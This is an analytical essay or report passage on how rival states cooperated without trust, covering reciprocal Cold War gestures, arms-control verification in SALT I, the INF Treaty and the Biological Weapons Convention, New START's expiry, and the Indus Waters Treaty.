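Psychologists tested parts of the plan in laboratories. In *Inducing Trust* (1968), Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick had students play a simulated arms race in which each could convert missiles into factories. Some students played each other, while others faced a preset strategy that either matched their moves or disarmed slightly more than they did. Students facing either strategy disarmed more than those playing each other, so reciprocity worked without the extra generosity.

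Svenn Lindskold studied the effect of announcements in a series of experiments from the 1970s onwards. Players in a prisoner's dilemma, even those he had identified as competitive, cooperated more with an opponent who promised to cooperate and then did so. They could see that the opponent's announcements had been accurate so far, so they did not need to judge its character. But the experimenter made sure the opponent kept its word, whereas a government has to consider that an adversary may keep many small promises in order to profit from breaking a large one.

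### Kennedy's speech of June 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and within days Khrushchev welcomed it and said he was stopping production of strategic bombers. In August the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. Kennedy approved a large sale of wheat to the Soviet Union in October.

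The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of ideas like Osgood's in his 1967 article *The Kennedy Experiment*. He observed that both sides gave up very little in their opening moves. The United States had recently finished a round of tests and still had results to analyse, and the Soviet bombers were probably going out of production anyway. This made the case more interesting to him, because gestures with little military value had apparently reduced hostility enough for serious negotiation. He thought the process slowed that autumn and ended when Kennedy was assassinated in November. According to the Belfer Center article, he missed further steps under President Johnson.

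The order of events fits Etzioni's reading, but other explanations fit it too. Eight months before Kennedy's speech, the Cuban missile crisis had shown both leaders how close they could come to nuclear war. Khrushchev had also agreed to the Moscow test-ban talks before Kennedy announced them in the speech, so the speech cannot have caused that agreement. It may have made the talks easier, but there is no comparable case without a speech to test this against.

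The promise about atmospheric testing required little faith in Khrushchev. Each side would know at once if the other tested in the atmosphere, and the Americans had learned from 1961 to stay ready to respond. When Kennedy sought military support for the treaty, he promised to maintain the ability to resume such tests promptly. That shortened the lead the Soviets could gain by resuming first, whatever Khrushchev intended.

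### Less material for bombs, 1964

American presidents since Eisenhower had wanted to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, as the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010) recounts. In January 1964 President Johnson said the United States was already reducing its output and offered to close more plants if the Soviet Union did the same, "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides". In February officials drafted a message that proposed inspecting some of the closed facilities, according to a note in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

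On 20 April, Johnson announced a further cut in enriched uranium production over four years. Together with earlier reductions, this would lower plutonium output by 20 per cent and enriched uranium output by 40 per cent, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Moscow promised cuts of its own the same day. Neither side had agreed to inspections, and Realtime1960s notes that nobody in the West knew how far the Soviet promise would reduce total output.

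In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, sent just before the announcements, Khrushchev refused to name a figure for the Soviet cut in uranium production. He said he would decide its size after calculating what all the NATO countries produced, and complained that he knew nothing of France's plans. For plutonium, he promised to stop building two large reactors. Realists expect rival states to compare themselves with each other, as Khrushchev did with NATO. He still cooperated, but without a stated figure he could make the uranium cut as small as he liked.

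A few days later Johnson described the American cut as one in "unneeded nuclear materials". The United States would have saved money even if it had cut alone, so it was relying only on its own payoff. It stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and never resumed, even though the Soviet Union continued until the late 1980s, so its restraint probably did not depend on getting anything in return.

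Khrushchev said that the announcements were "not a disarmament measure". He was interested in the method, which he called "mutual example", and suggested using it to reduce troops in Germany. He would match an American withdrawal if it included troops stationed there permanently and West Germany did not replace them with its own. This was a harder bargain, because each side would have given up something it still wanted. His colleagues removed him from power that October.

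### The argument that trust was missing

On this evidence, reciprocal steps worked best when they required little sacrifice. In *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), the political scientist Deborah Larson argues that during the Cold War the two governments repeatedly failed to reach agreements that both wanted, because each suspected the other's motives. If she is right, expected gain alone was not enough to produce those agreements.

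A ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones, is a plausible example of an agreement that required trust as well as expected gain. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three, a small gap compared with what both said they would gain. But even if the Soviets misjudged American motives, they had another reason to fear inspection, because an honest inspector could still have reported that Moscow had fewer deliverable weapons than it claimed. To accept that risk, Khrushchev would have had to trust Washington in the strict sense, believing that it would not take advantage of his weakness.

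Andrew Kydd gives the most precise version of the argument in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, as in the stag hunt, and untrustworthy if it would rather exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither state can see which kind the other is, so a trustworthy state has to prove itself with a concession that an untrustworthy one would not make. The concession must also be small enough for the state to survive if the other side exploits it.

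Suppose an American official puts the chance that Moscow is trustworthy at 30 per cent. Moscow then makes a concession that a trustworthy government would make nine times in ten and an untrustworthy one eight times in ten. The official should raise the estimate only to about 33 per cent. If an untrustworthy government would make the concession only one time in ten, the estimate should rise to about 79 per cent. In the stag hunt described earlier, a player had to be two-thirds sure that the other would cooperate, so only the concession that an untrustworthy government would rarely make could be enough.

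A government that planned to cheat would also give up obsolete bombers, which is a serious criticism of Osgood and of Etzioni's reading of 1963. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, made a similarly small concession when he halted Soviet nuclear tests that August. The halt lasted about eighteen months, but the Reagan administration went on testing.

Gorbachev gave up more in his later concessions. In 1987 he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Kydd argues that a leader who hoped to dominate Europe would not have given up so much, and that Western governments were right to change their opinion of him.

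In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler argues that even concessions that require real sacrifice can fail to reassure a suspicious government, which may see them as weakness or a trick. He thinks Reagan interpreted Gorbachev's moves more generously because the two men had come to trust each other in their meetings. This could explain why the moves persuaded Reagan sooner than they would have persuaded another president. The explanation is difficult to test because the meetings and the concessions happened in the same years.

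The main alternative explanation is economic. In the 1980s the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent 15 to 17 per cent of its national product on defence, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline gave Soviet leaders strong reasons to retreat. If they are right, Gorbachev's concessions are weaker evidence of his intentions, because an aggressive government that had run out of money might have made them too. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser to President George H. W. Bush, suspected in early 1989 that Gorbachev wanted a pause in which to rebuild Soviet strength.

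The budget explains why Moscow wanted to spend less, but not why Washington responded with restraint instead of pressing its advantage. To do that, American officials had to think that the Soviet Union had become less dangerous. Moscow's decision to let Eastern Europe go is the best evidence for Kydd's argument, because a government that only wanted a pause would have tried to keep a region it could not easily take back. However, losing Eastern Europe also made a Soviet attack on the West much harder, whatever Moscow intended, so Western officials' beliefs about Gorbachev were only part of the reason they could relax.

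Kydd's definition, like the payoffs in the two games, does not show why a state would prefer to cooperate. If Gorbachev cut his forces because an empire had become a burden, the West needed to understand his interests but did not need to think he was good. That is compatible with Axelrod's claim. Kydd instead disputes the idea that a durable relationship is enough for cooperation, since the superpowers had expected for forty years to go on dealing with each other before the arms race ended.

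### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–1992

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush promised to destroy all American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. He also promised to take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Gorbachev replied eight days later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to move naval weapons into storage. The Soviet Union collapsed in December, and in January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed Gorbachev's promises and added to them.

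Gorbachev went beyond tactical weapons. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev mentions in his diary a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a plan to cut the armed forces by 700,000 people. The National Security Archive (2016) says that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. The United States therefore now wanted something it had once declined, but by then both its opinion of the Soviet Union and its military needs had changed.

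Each government had reasons to make many of the cuts alone. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the United States needed fewer nuclear weapons overseas, hoped to save money and faced growing anti-nuclear feeling in Germany and South Korea. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had even proposed giving up all tactical weapons at sea, but civilian officials insisted on keeping some warheads in storage. Bush also reserved the right to put naval weapons back in a crisis.

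Moscow wanted to bring its weapons back from republics that were breaking away. Sokov and Potter describe how a nationalist group in Azerbaijan tried to seize some of them. An American intelligence assessment, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), concluded that Gorbachev's motives were mainly political. He wanted to keep nuclear weapons under central control and to show that he was still a credible negotiating partner. The weapons were also much less useful by then, because Soviet forces were leaving Eastern Europe and no longer planned an offensive into the West.

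The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep tactical nuclear weapons away from separatists and rebels. The United States would get this benefit only if the Soviet Union kept its word, but the shared interest gave the Soviet Union strong reason to do so. The former Soviet republics of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine kept their promise to return all tactical weapons to Russia by July 1992.

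### Counting the warheads

The initiatives included no data exchange and no verification. Gorbachev had proposed a binding treaty with both, but Washington was not ready to negotiate one. The assessment of November 1991 put the Soviet stockpile at 7,500 to 15,000 tactical warheads, in 146 places. It estimated that the promises would lead to the destruction of 4,000 to 9,000 of them. The high and low estimates of the stockpile differed by 7,500 warheads, more than the low estimate of the cut, so the Americans could not have confirmed the cut by counting what remained.

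Later estimates did not settle the matter. Those in the next table are not directly comparable, because some include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) give the most recent estimates in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, and say they do not have high confidence in their own figure.

| Date of stockpile | Soviet or Russian tactical warheads | Reported by |
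|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7,500 to 15,000 | Director of Central Intelligence |
| 1991 | 12,000 to nearly 21,700 | Arms Control Association |
| Early 2000s | About 5,000, of which about 2,000 operational | Sokov and Potter |
| 2026 | About 1,794 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2026 | Up to 2,000 (US military estimate) | Kristensen and colleagues |

An analysis in Riddle, an online publication about Russia, gives a much lower estimate, about 520. Every estimate implies a very large reduction since 1991, but none shows whether Russia did exactly what it promised. In 2004 Russian diplomats said their country had cut the Soviet tactical arsenal by 75 per cent. Such a cut would leave 1,875 warheads if the arsenal had been 7,500, and 5,425 if it had been 21,700.

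The two sides also disagreed about what they had promised. Americans took "central storage" to mean places far from the ships and aircraft that would use the warheads, while Russians took it to mean any store run by the responsible department of the defence ministry, which could be at a naval base. American intelligence noticed the ambiguity within weeks of Gorbachev's speech. A treaty negotiation would probably have revealed the difference, but it would also have delayed the withdrawal when speed mattered most.

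The United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 and destroying them in 2003. The country now has about 230 tactical weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*. In 1991 it had nearly 5,000 deployed overseas alone. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not publicly accounted for several categories of weapons it had promised to eliminate.

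### Restraint after good relations ended

The reductions probably did not depend on trust, because they appear to have continued as relations worsened. After the Kosovo war of 1999, Russia and NATO stopped exchanging even percentages. In late 2004 Moscow declared that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, which its foreign ministry described as a goodwill gesture. Yet Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely finished the promised reductions two or three years later. In 2018, with relations much worse, the foreign ministry said the initiatives remained "fully relevant".

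Changed beliefs may have been necessary in 1991, since it is hard to imagine Bush withdrawing these weapons while he expected a Soviet invasion. But they do not explain why Russia kept dismantling weapons when it was again treating NATO as an opponent. The simplest explanation is that Russia had no use for thousands of ageing battlefield warheads and did not want to pay for them. Wheeler's account of personal trust also fits these reductions poorly, because they continued after Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin had all left office.

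Russia kept the tactical nuclear weapons it found useful. It still has many more than the United States, and it has built new missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Sokov and Potter nevertheless count the initiatives as a success, because they led to deeper cuts than any treaty had achieved.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed another arrangement without inspectors, offering to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty on long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. Kristensen and colleagues report that Washington rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal", and that Russia has said it intends to keep to the limits for now. Russia stopped supplying the treaty's data on its warheads after September 2022, so outside estimates of its compliance will become less certain each year.

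## Arms treaties between parties that expected cheating

The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their weapons through formal treaties. Negotiators on each side assumed the other would cheat if it could do so safely.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, limit its violence or reduce the cost of preparing for it. Enemies can want all of these things and remain enemies. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, advised negotiators of every kind to make their agreements depend less on trust. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), he and William Ury suggest that talks should "proceed independent of trust" and that negotiators should routinely check what the other side tells them, which gives each side less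 reason to lie.

### SALT I: counting from space

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, ended on 26 May 1972, when President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for such missiles for five years, which left the United States with about 1,050 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The Americans accepted the smaller number partly because they had more bombers and more warheads.

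Each side could save money by limiting defences that the other would have tried to overwhelm with more missiles. Governments also had less cooperative motives. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of arms control, and argues that Nixon pursued several of them in negotiating the ABM Treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for a stable balance cannot alone explain the talks, because the superpowers also wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.

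The SALT I agreements did not require either side to admit the other's inspectors. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, researchers had worked intensively on ways to check compliance without entering the other side's territory. The agreements relied on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other equipment that a country uses to watch another from outside. In Article V of the Interim Agreement, which NTI reproduces, each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide its own weapons in ways that would impede verification. The promise not to interfere with satellites was close to self-enforcing, because a government that blinded its rival's satellites could expect to lose its own.

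Satellite photographs showed silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. The treaty shifted part of the arms race to warheads, and both countries put several warheads on many of their missiles.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman test a theory of when arms control is possible by comparing SALT I with an American proposal of 1964 to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences. The freeze would have needed extensive inspections, which Moscow rejected. American officials privately disliked them too, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads. Coe and Vaynman think the SALT I talks succeeded eight years later because better satellites had made inspectors unnecessary.

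The comparison is suggestive, but more than satellites had changed. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in weapon numbers. By 1972 it had caught up, so it had more to gain from stopping.

Photographs also needed interpretation. The Interim Agreement banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, but American analysts soon saw the Soviet Union digging new silos. The Soviet government said they were launch control centres. The American government eventually accepted this, but the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the silos among alleged Soviet violations. The two governments had set up a joint commission to discuss such questions, so an ambiguous photograph did not have to lead straight to retaliation.

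### The INF Treaty: inspectors at the gate

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the SS-20, a mobile missile that the Soviet Union began deploying in the mid-1970s. It carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe from Soviet territory. In late 1979 NATO offered talks while preparing to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe. Some could reach Moscow within minutes, so both sides stood to gain from a ban. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, and formal talks resumed in March 1985.

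President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the treaty required the two countries to destroy 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. A complete ban made evidence easier to interpret than a numerical limit would have, since even one missile of a banned type would be a violation.

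The treaty gave each side five kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | What the inspectors did |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Compared the missiles at each site with the numbers the other side had declared |
| Elimination | Watched the other side destroy its missiles |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a site had stopped all work on banned missiles |
| Short-notice | Revisited declared sites, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 a year by the end |
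| Portal monitoring | Lived outside one former missile plant in each country and checked what left it |

The Americans had a monitoring post at Votkinsk in the Urals, and the Soviets had one at Magna in Utah. Each post had up to 30 inspectors, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that the Americans insisted on permanent posts because Votkinsk, which had made the SS-20, still made the SS-25. The SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, looked very similar to the SS-20 from outside.

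In the first round of talks, Washington had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Its officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, where they could look for details of stealth aircraft and radar. Sceptics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The Americans settled for access to declared sites and a scanner at Votkinsk. The two missiles had identical first stages but different second stages, so the scanner let inspectors tell them apart without opening the canister. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

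Soviet leaders had changed their minds about inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him because they had concluded that inspection would embarrass the army more than it would endanger the country. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access to the inside of missile factories, while the Americans wanted inspectors to stay at the gate.

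When Reagan signed the treaty, he quoted a Russian proverb he liked, "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev replied that Reagan repeated it at every meeting. But posting inspectors outside a rival's factory for thirteen years is reliance rather than trust. Coe and Vaynman note that American planners knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. They could accept this risk partly because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have made little difference.

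The right to inspect ended on schedule in 2001, while the ban continued. In 2014 the United States declared that Russia had violated the treaty, and later identified the weapon as a cruise missile called the 9M729. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the 2016 meeting made no progress. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019.

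American intelligence seems to have found the missile without inspectors, so the treaty did not fail for lack of detection. But the United States could not find a penalty that would make Russia give the missile up. The treaty had also become less useful to both countries. Vladimir Putin had complained as early as 2007 that Russia's neighbours were building missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having, and American planners wanted similar missiles to use against China. This supports Axelrod's view that cooperation depends on gains. But each government's opinion of the other had also worsened during those years, so the case does not cleanly separate the effect of gains from that of trust.

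### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It gave nobody the right to inspect. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had little to lose by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, without asking for anything in return. His advisers doubted their military value, because germs take days to act, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation against a biological attack. It also had an interest in keeping biological weapons unattractive, since a poor country could make them far more cheaply than nuclear ones.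 Public anger over chemical and biological weapons had grown after thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah in 1968, and giving up germ weapons was an easy way to respond.

Washington therefore relied on its own payoff, although Soviet cheating could still put American lives at risk.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. By common estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the late 1980s, working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

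In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak and asked for an explanation in 1980, but they had no right to visit the city. Independent scientists who went there after the Soviet collapse found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

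Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

The theory of repeated games predicts cheating under these conditions. The chance of detection was low, and detection would have had few consequences for Moscow because the United States had no wish to resume its own programme. Mutual suspicion may also have contributed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American programme had continued in secret. He changed his mind after touring American sites in 1991. If other Soviet officials thought as he did, American restraint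 gained the United States nothing in Moscow, because people there could not see it.

Governments have still not added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In their history of the Soviet programme, which Coe and Vaynman quote, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas say that the United States passed up the chance in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme. It also rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. Despite enormous Soviet cheating, the United States thus preferred going without inspections in Russia to accepting them at home.

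### When inspection is a threat

Coe and Vaynman explain this choice with what they call the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector looking for banned weapons may also learn where other weapons are, how well the army guards them and how to attack them. The inspected country therefore has to worry about how the inspector's government will use that information.

In their model, one state can arm in secret, and another can respond by attacking or arming in turn. A deal must give the second state a high enough chance of catching a violation to deter the first from cheating. It must also reveal so little else that the second state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

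Suppose, for illustration, that a government will comply only if it faces at least a 60 per cent chance each year of being caught. Satellites alone provide a 20 per cent chance, and each military base the government opens to inspectors adds 10 percentage points. With no bases open, attacking would leave the inspecting side 10 points worse off than keeping the deal. What it learns at each base makes an attack 3 points more attractive.

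| Bases open to inspectors | Chance of catching a violation | Value of attacking, compared with keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −10 |
| 3 | 50% | −1 |
| 4 | 60% | +2 |

The inspecting side needs access to four bases, but the other side can safely open only three. Both would gain from a deal, but no number of inspections makes one possible. Better satellites could solve the problem, as Coe and Vaynman think they did for SALT I. If satellites alone gave a 30 per cent chance of detection, access to three bases would be enough. A scanner like the one at Votkinsk could also solve it. If each inspection with the scanner made an attack only 2 points more attractive, the inspected side could safely open four bases.

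Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected country could open everything to inspection without fear. If it then cheated, its rival would notice at once and respond just as it would have without a deal, so neither side would need to trust the other. This claim is stronger than Axelrod's, since he requires the response to come before the cheat's lead becomes decisive. It is most convincing when the deal leaves the rival's ability to respond intact. A state that has closed its weapons factories under the deal may need longer to respond than it would have without a deal.

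The trade-off is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make and easy to mistake for civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places. Biological weapons fit this description well. A laboratory studying anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one studying it for a weapon, and both may hold secrets that the government has good reason to keep.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's main example. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Saddam lived in the presidential palaces, which were also large enough to conceal weapons work. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Captured recordings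 show him and his officials discussing the risk that the inspectors posed to the regime.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection, and Iraq and the United States would have avoided the 2003 war. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because Washington had made Saddam's removal its official policy in 1998, and he could not be sure that proving he had disarmed would end the effort to overthrow him. If it would not, he needed an assurance about American intentions that inspections could not provide.

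The same problem arose between the world wars. British naval leaders opposed inspections in the early 1930s because their stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If France discovered this, it might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

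According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how important the cases were, but doesn't measure how much of the spending was caused by the trade-off between transparency and security. Their documents show that officials in several countries worried about this trade-off. The inspected side has to rely on its rival's incentives, confident that attacking would still leave the rival worse off, even after it had seen inside the inspected side's bases.

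### Methods for making trust less necessary

Negotiators often make agreements safer between governments that expect cheating by limiting weapons that outsiders can see. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 restricted large warships, which shipyards took years to build in the open. A French delegate remarked that it was difficult to lay a keel without the world knowing. The same governments failed to limit military aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. They saved money on the weapons they could count and kept competing in others, as also happened with SALT I.

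Disarming in stages limits what either side can gain by cheating at any point. The INF Treaty gave the parties eighteen months to destroy their shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than 900 missiles in the first stage, and the Federation of American Scientists records that American inspectors watched every elimination. Either side could have stopped if the other had fallen behind. A 1959 Soviet proposal would also have expanded inspections as disarmament advanced, so that each side revealed its most sensitive secrets only after its rival had become less able to exploit them.

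The parties can also act at the same time, so that neither has to disarm first. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their INF missiles in parallel. The United States eliminated its last cruise missile on 1 May 1991 and its last Pershing II on 6 May, and the Soviet Union eliminated its last SS-20 on 12 May. Because the Soviet Union had started with many more missiles, the schedule matched the two sides' finishing dates rather than the number of missiles each destroyed.

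A third party can sometimes inspect a country's secrets and report only whether the country has kept its promises. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored reactors and centrifuge plants closely. Iran did not open its military bases in the same way, and Coe and Vaynman point out that easy access to them could have given the United States targets for an attack. This arrangement works only if the third party is honest and hard to infiltrate. The United Nations teams in Iraq were infiltrated, which gave other governments a reason to doubt later inspectors.

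Inspections may also need the consent of countries that don't carry them out. Many INF missiles stood on allied territory, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that the two superpowers needed the host countries' consent. West Germany, which was not a party to the treaty, owned 72 missiles. It announced that it would dismantle them if the superpowers scrapped theirs, which settled a Soviet objection and kept the treaty bilateral.

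Negotiators usually leave each side able to respond to a breach. The INF Treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, so both sides kept similar weapons on ships and aircraft. Sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile based on one its navy already used. This ability to respond quickly protected the United States from a sudden disadvantage, but it had not deterred the Russian violation.

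Most such treaties allow withdrawal. Under the Interim Agreement, a party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". A government that expects to be able to leave can accept limits that it would otherwise refuse. If a rival withdraws openly, the notice also gives the other side more time to respond. An exit clause does not prevent a government from staying in the treaty and cheating, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

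### New START after its expiry

New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. It also provided for inspections, which stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

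Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If there was such a deal, it did not last. By October the two countries had no treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, no tacit understanding and no talks, according to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. They still had a few Cold War agreements meant to prevent misunderstandings.

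Putin offered to keep to the old limits without inspectors. The Americans could have counted launchers by satellite but would have known less about how many warheads each missile carried. Their main objection, however, concerned China. Kommersant reports that Washington did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own. A deal with Russia alone had become less valuable to the United States, regardless of how much it trusted Russia.

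China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Beijing has long said the other two must make deep cuts before it accepts limits. Russia wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons too. In March 2026, President Macron said France would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size, which would make any limit that included France harder to check.

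On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the three largest nuclear powers met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set no limits or steps towards them. President Trump said that China had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons if it stopped its build-up, and that this would be hard for him. In his own statement, Xi Jinping did not repeat China's demand that the others cut first. He may have been signalling flexibility, but Kang reports that China's position has not changed.

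An agreement among the United States, Russia and China would be harder to enforce than the Cold War treaties. If China exceeded its limit and the United States responded by building more missiles, those missiles would also threaten Russia, which might have kept its promises.

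## The Indus Waters Treaty: sixty-five years between enemies, then suspension

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty on 19 September 1960 and kept to it for almost sixty-five years, longer than any Cold War missile treaty lasted. They fought three wars in that time. In April 2025 India announced that it was holding the treaty in abeyance. Each government had distrusted the other from the start, so distrust alone cannot explain why India stopped when it did.

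### Dividing the rivers

The 1947 border cut through Punjab's irrigation canals. Some of Pakistan's canals drew their water from headworks in India, and in April 1948 the government of Indian Punjab stopped the supply for about a month.

In 1951 David Lilienthal, a former head of the US Tennessee Valley Authority, suggested that India and Pakistan run the whole Indus basin as one system with help from the World Bank. Engineers could then have put each dam and canal where it would do the most good. But the two countries would have had to agree every season on how much water to store, when to release it and whose crops to sacrifice in a drought. In 1954 the Bank proposed dividing the rivers between them instead.

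Under the treaty, India has the three eastern rivers (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej) and Pakistan has the three western ones (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab). Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?* puts the shares at roughly 20 and 80 per cent of the total flow.

Dividing a resource reduces how much each side has to trust the other. India could dam the Sutlej and send its water to the deserts of Rajasthan without Pakistan's cooperation. Pakistan could irrigate from its own rivers, and India could no longer dry out Pakistan's canals by closing a headworks. But the division was wasteful, because neither country could store water in the other's valleys even where a dam would have served both.

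Dividing the rivers also left Pakistan more exposed than India. The western rivers cross Indian-held territory before they reach Pakistan, so Pakistan still had to rely on India's incentives to let the water through, while India depended on Pakistan for almost no water.

### Who paid for the new canals

Pakistan could not give up the eastern rivers until it had built dams and canals to bring water from the western rivers to the fields the eastern ones irrigated. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Indus Basin Development Fund Agreement* (1962) lists what each contributor promised, a total of about $895 million at the exchange rates of the time.

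| Contributor | Approximate amount, in millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| United States (grants, loans and Pakistani rupees) | 482 |
| India | 174 |
| Britain, West Germany, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (grants) | 130 |
| World Bank (loan to Pakistan) | 80 |
| Pakistan | 29 |

Outsiders paid for most of the settlement, and India paid a fixed £62 million in ten yearly instalments. According to the fund agreement, the outsiders' offer influenced Pakistan's decision to agree to the treaty.

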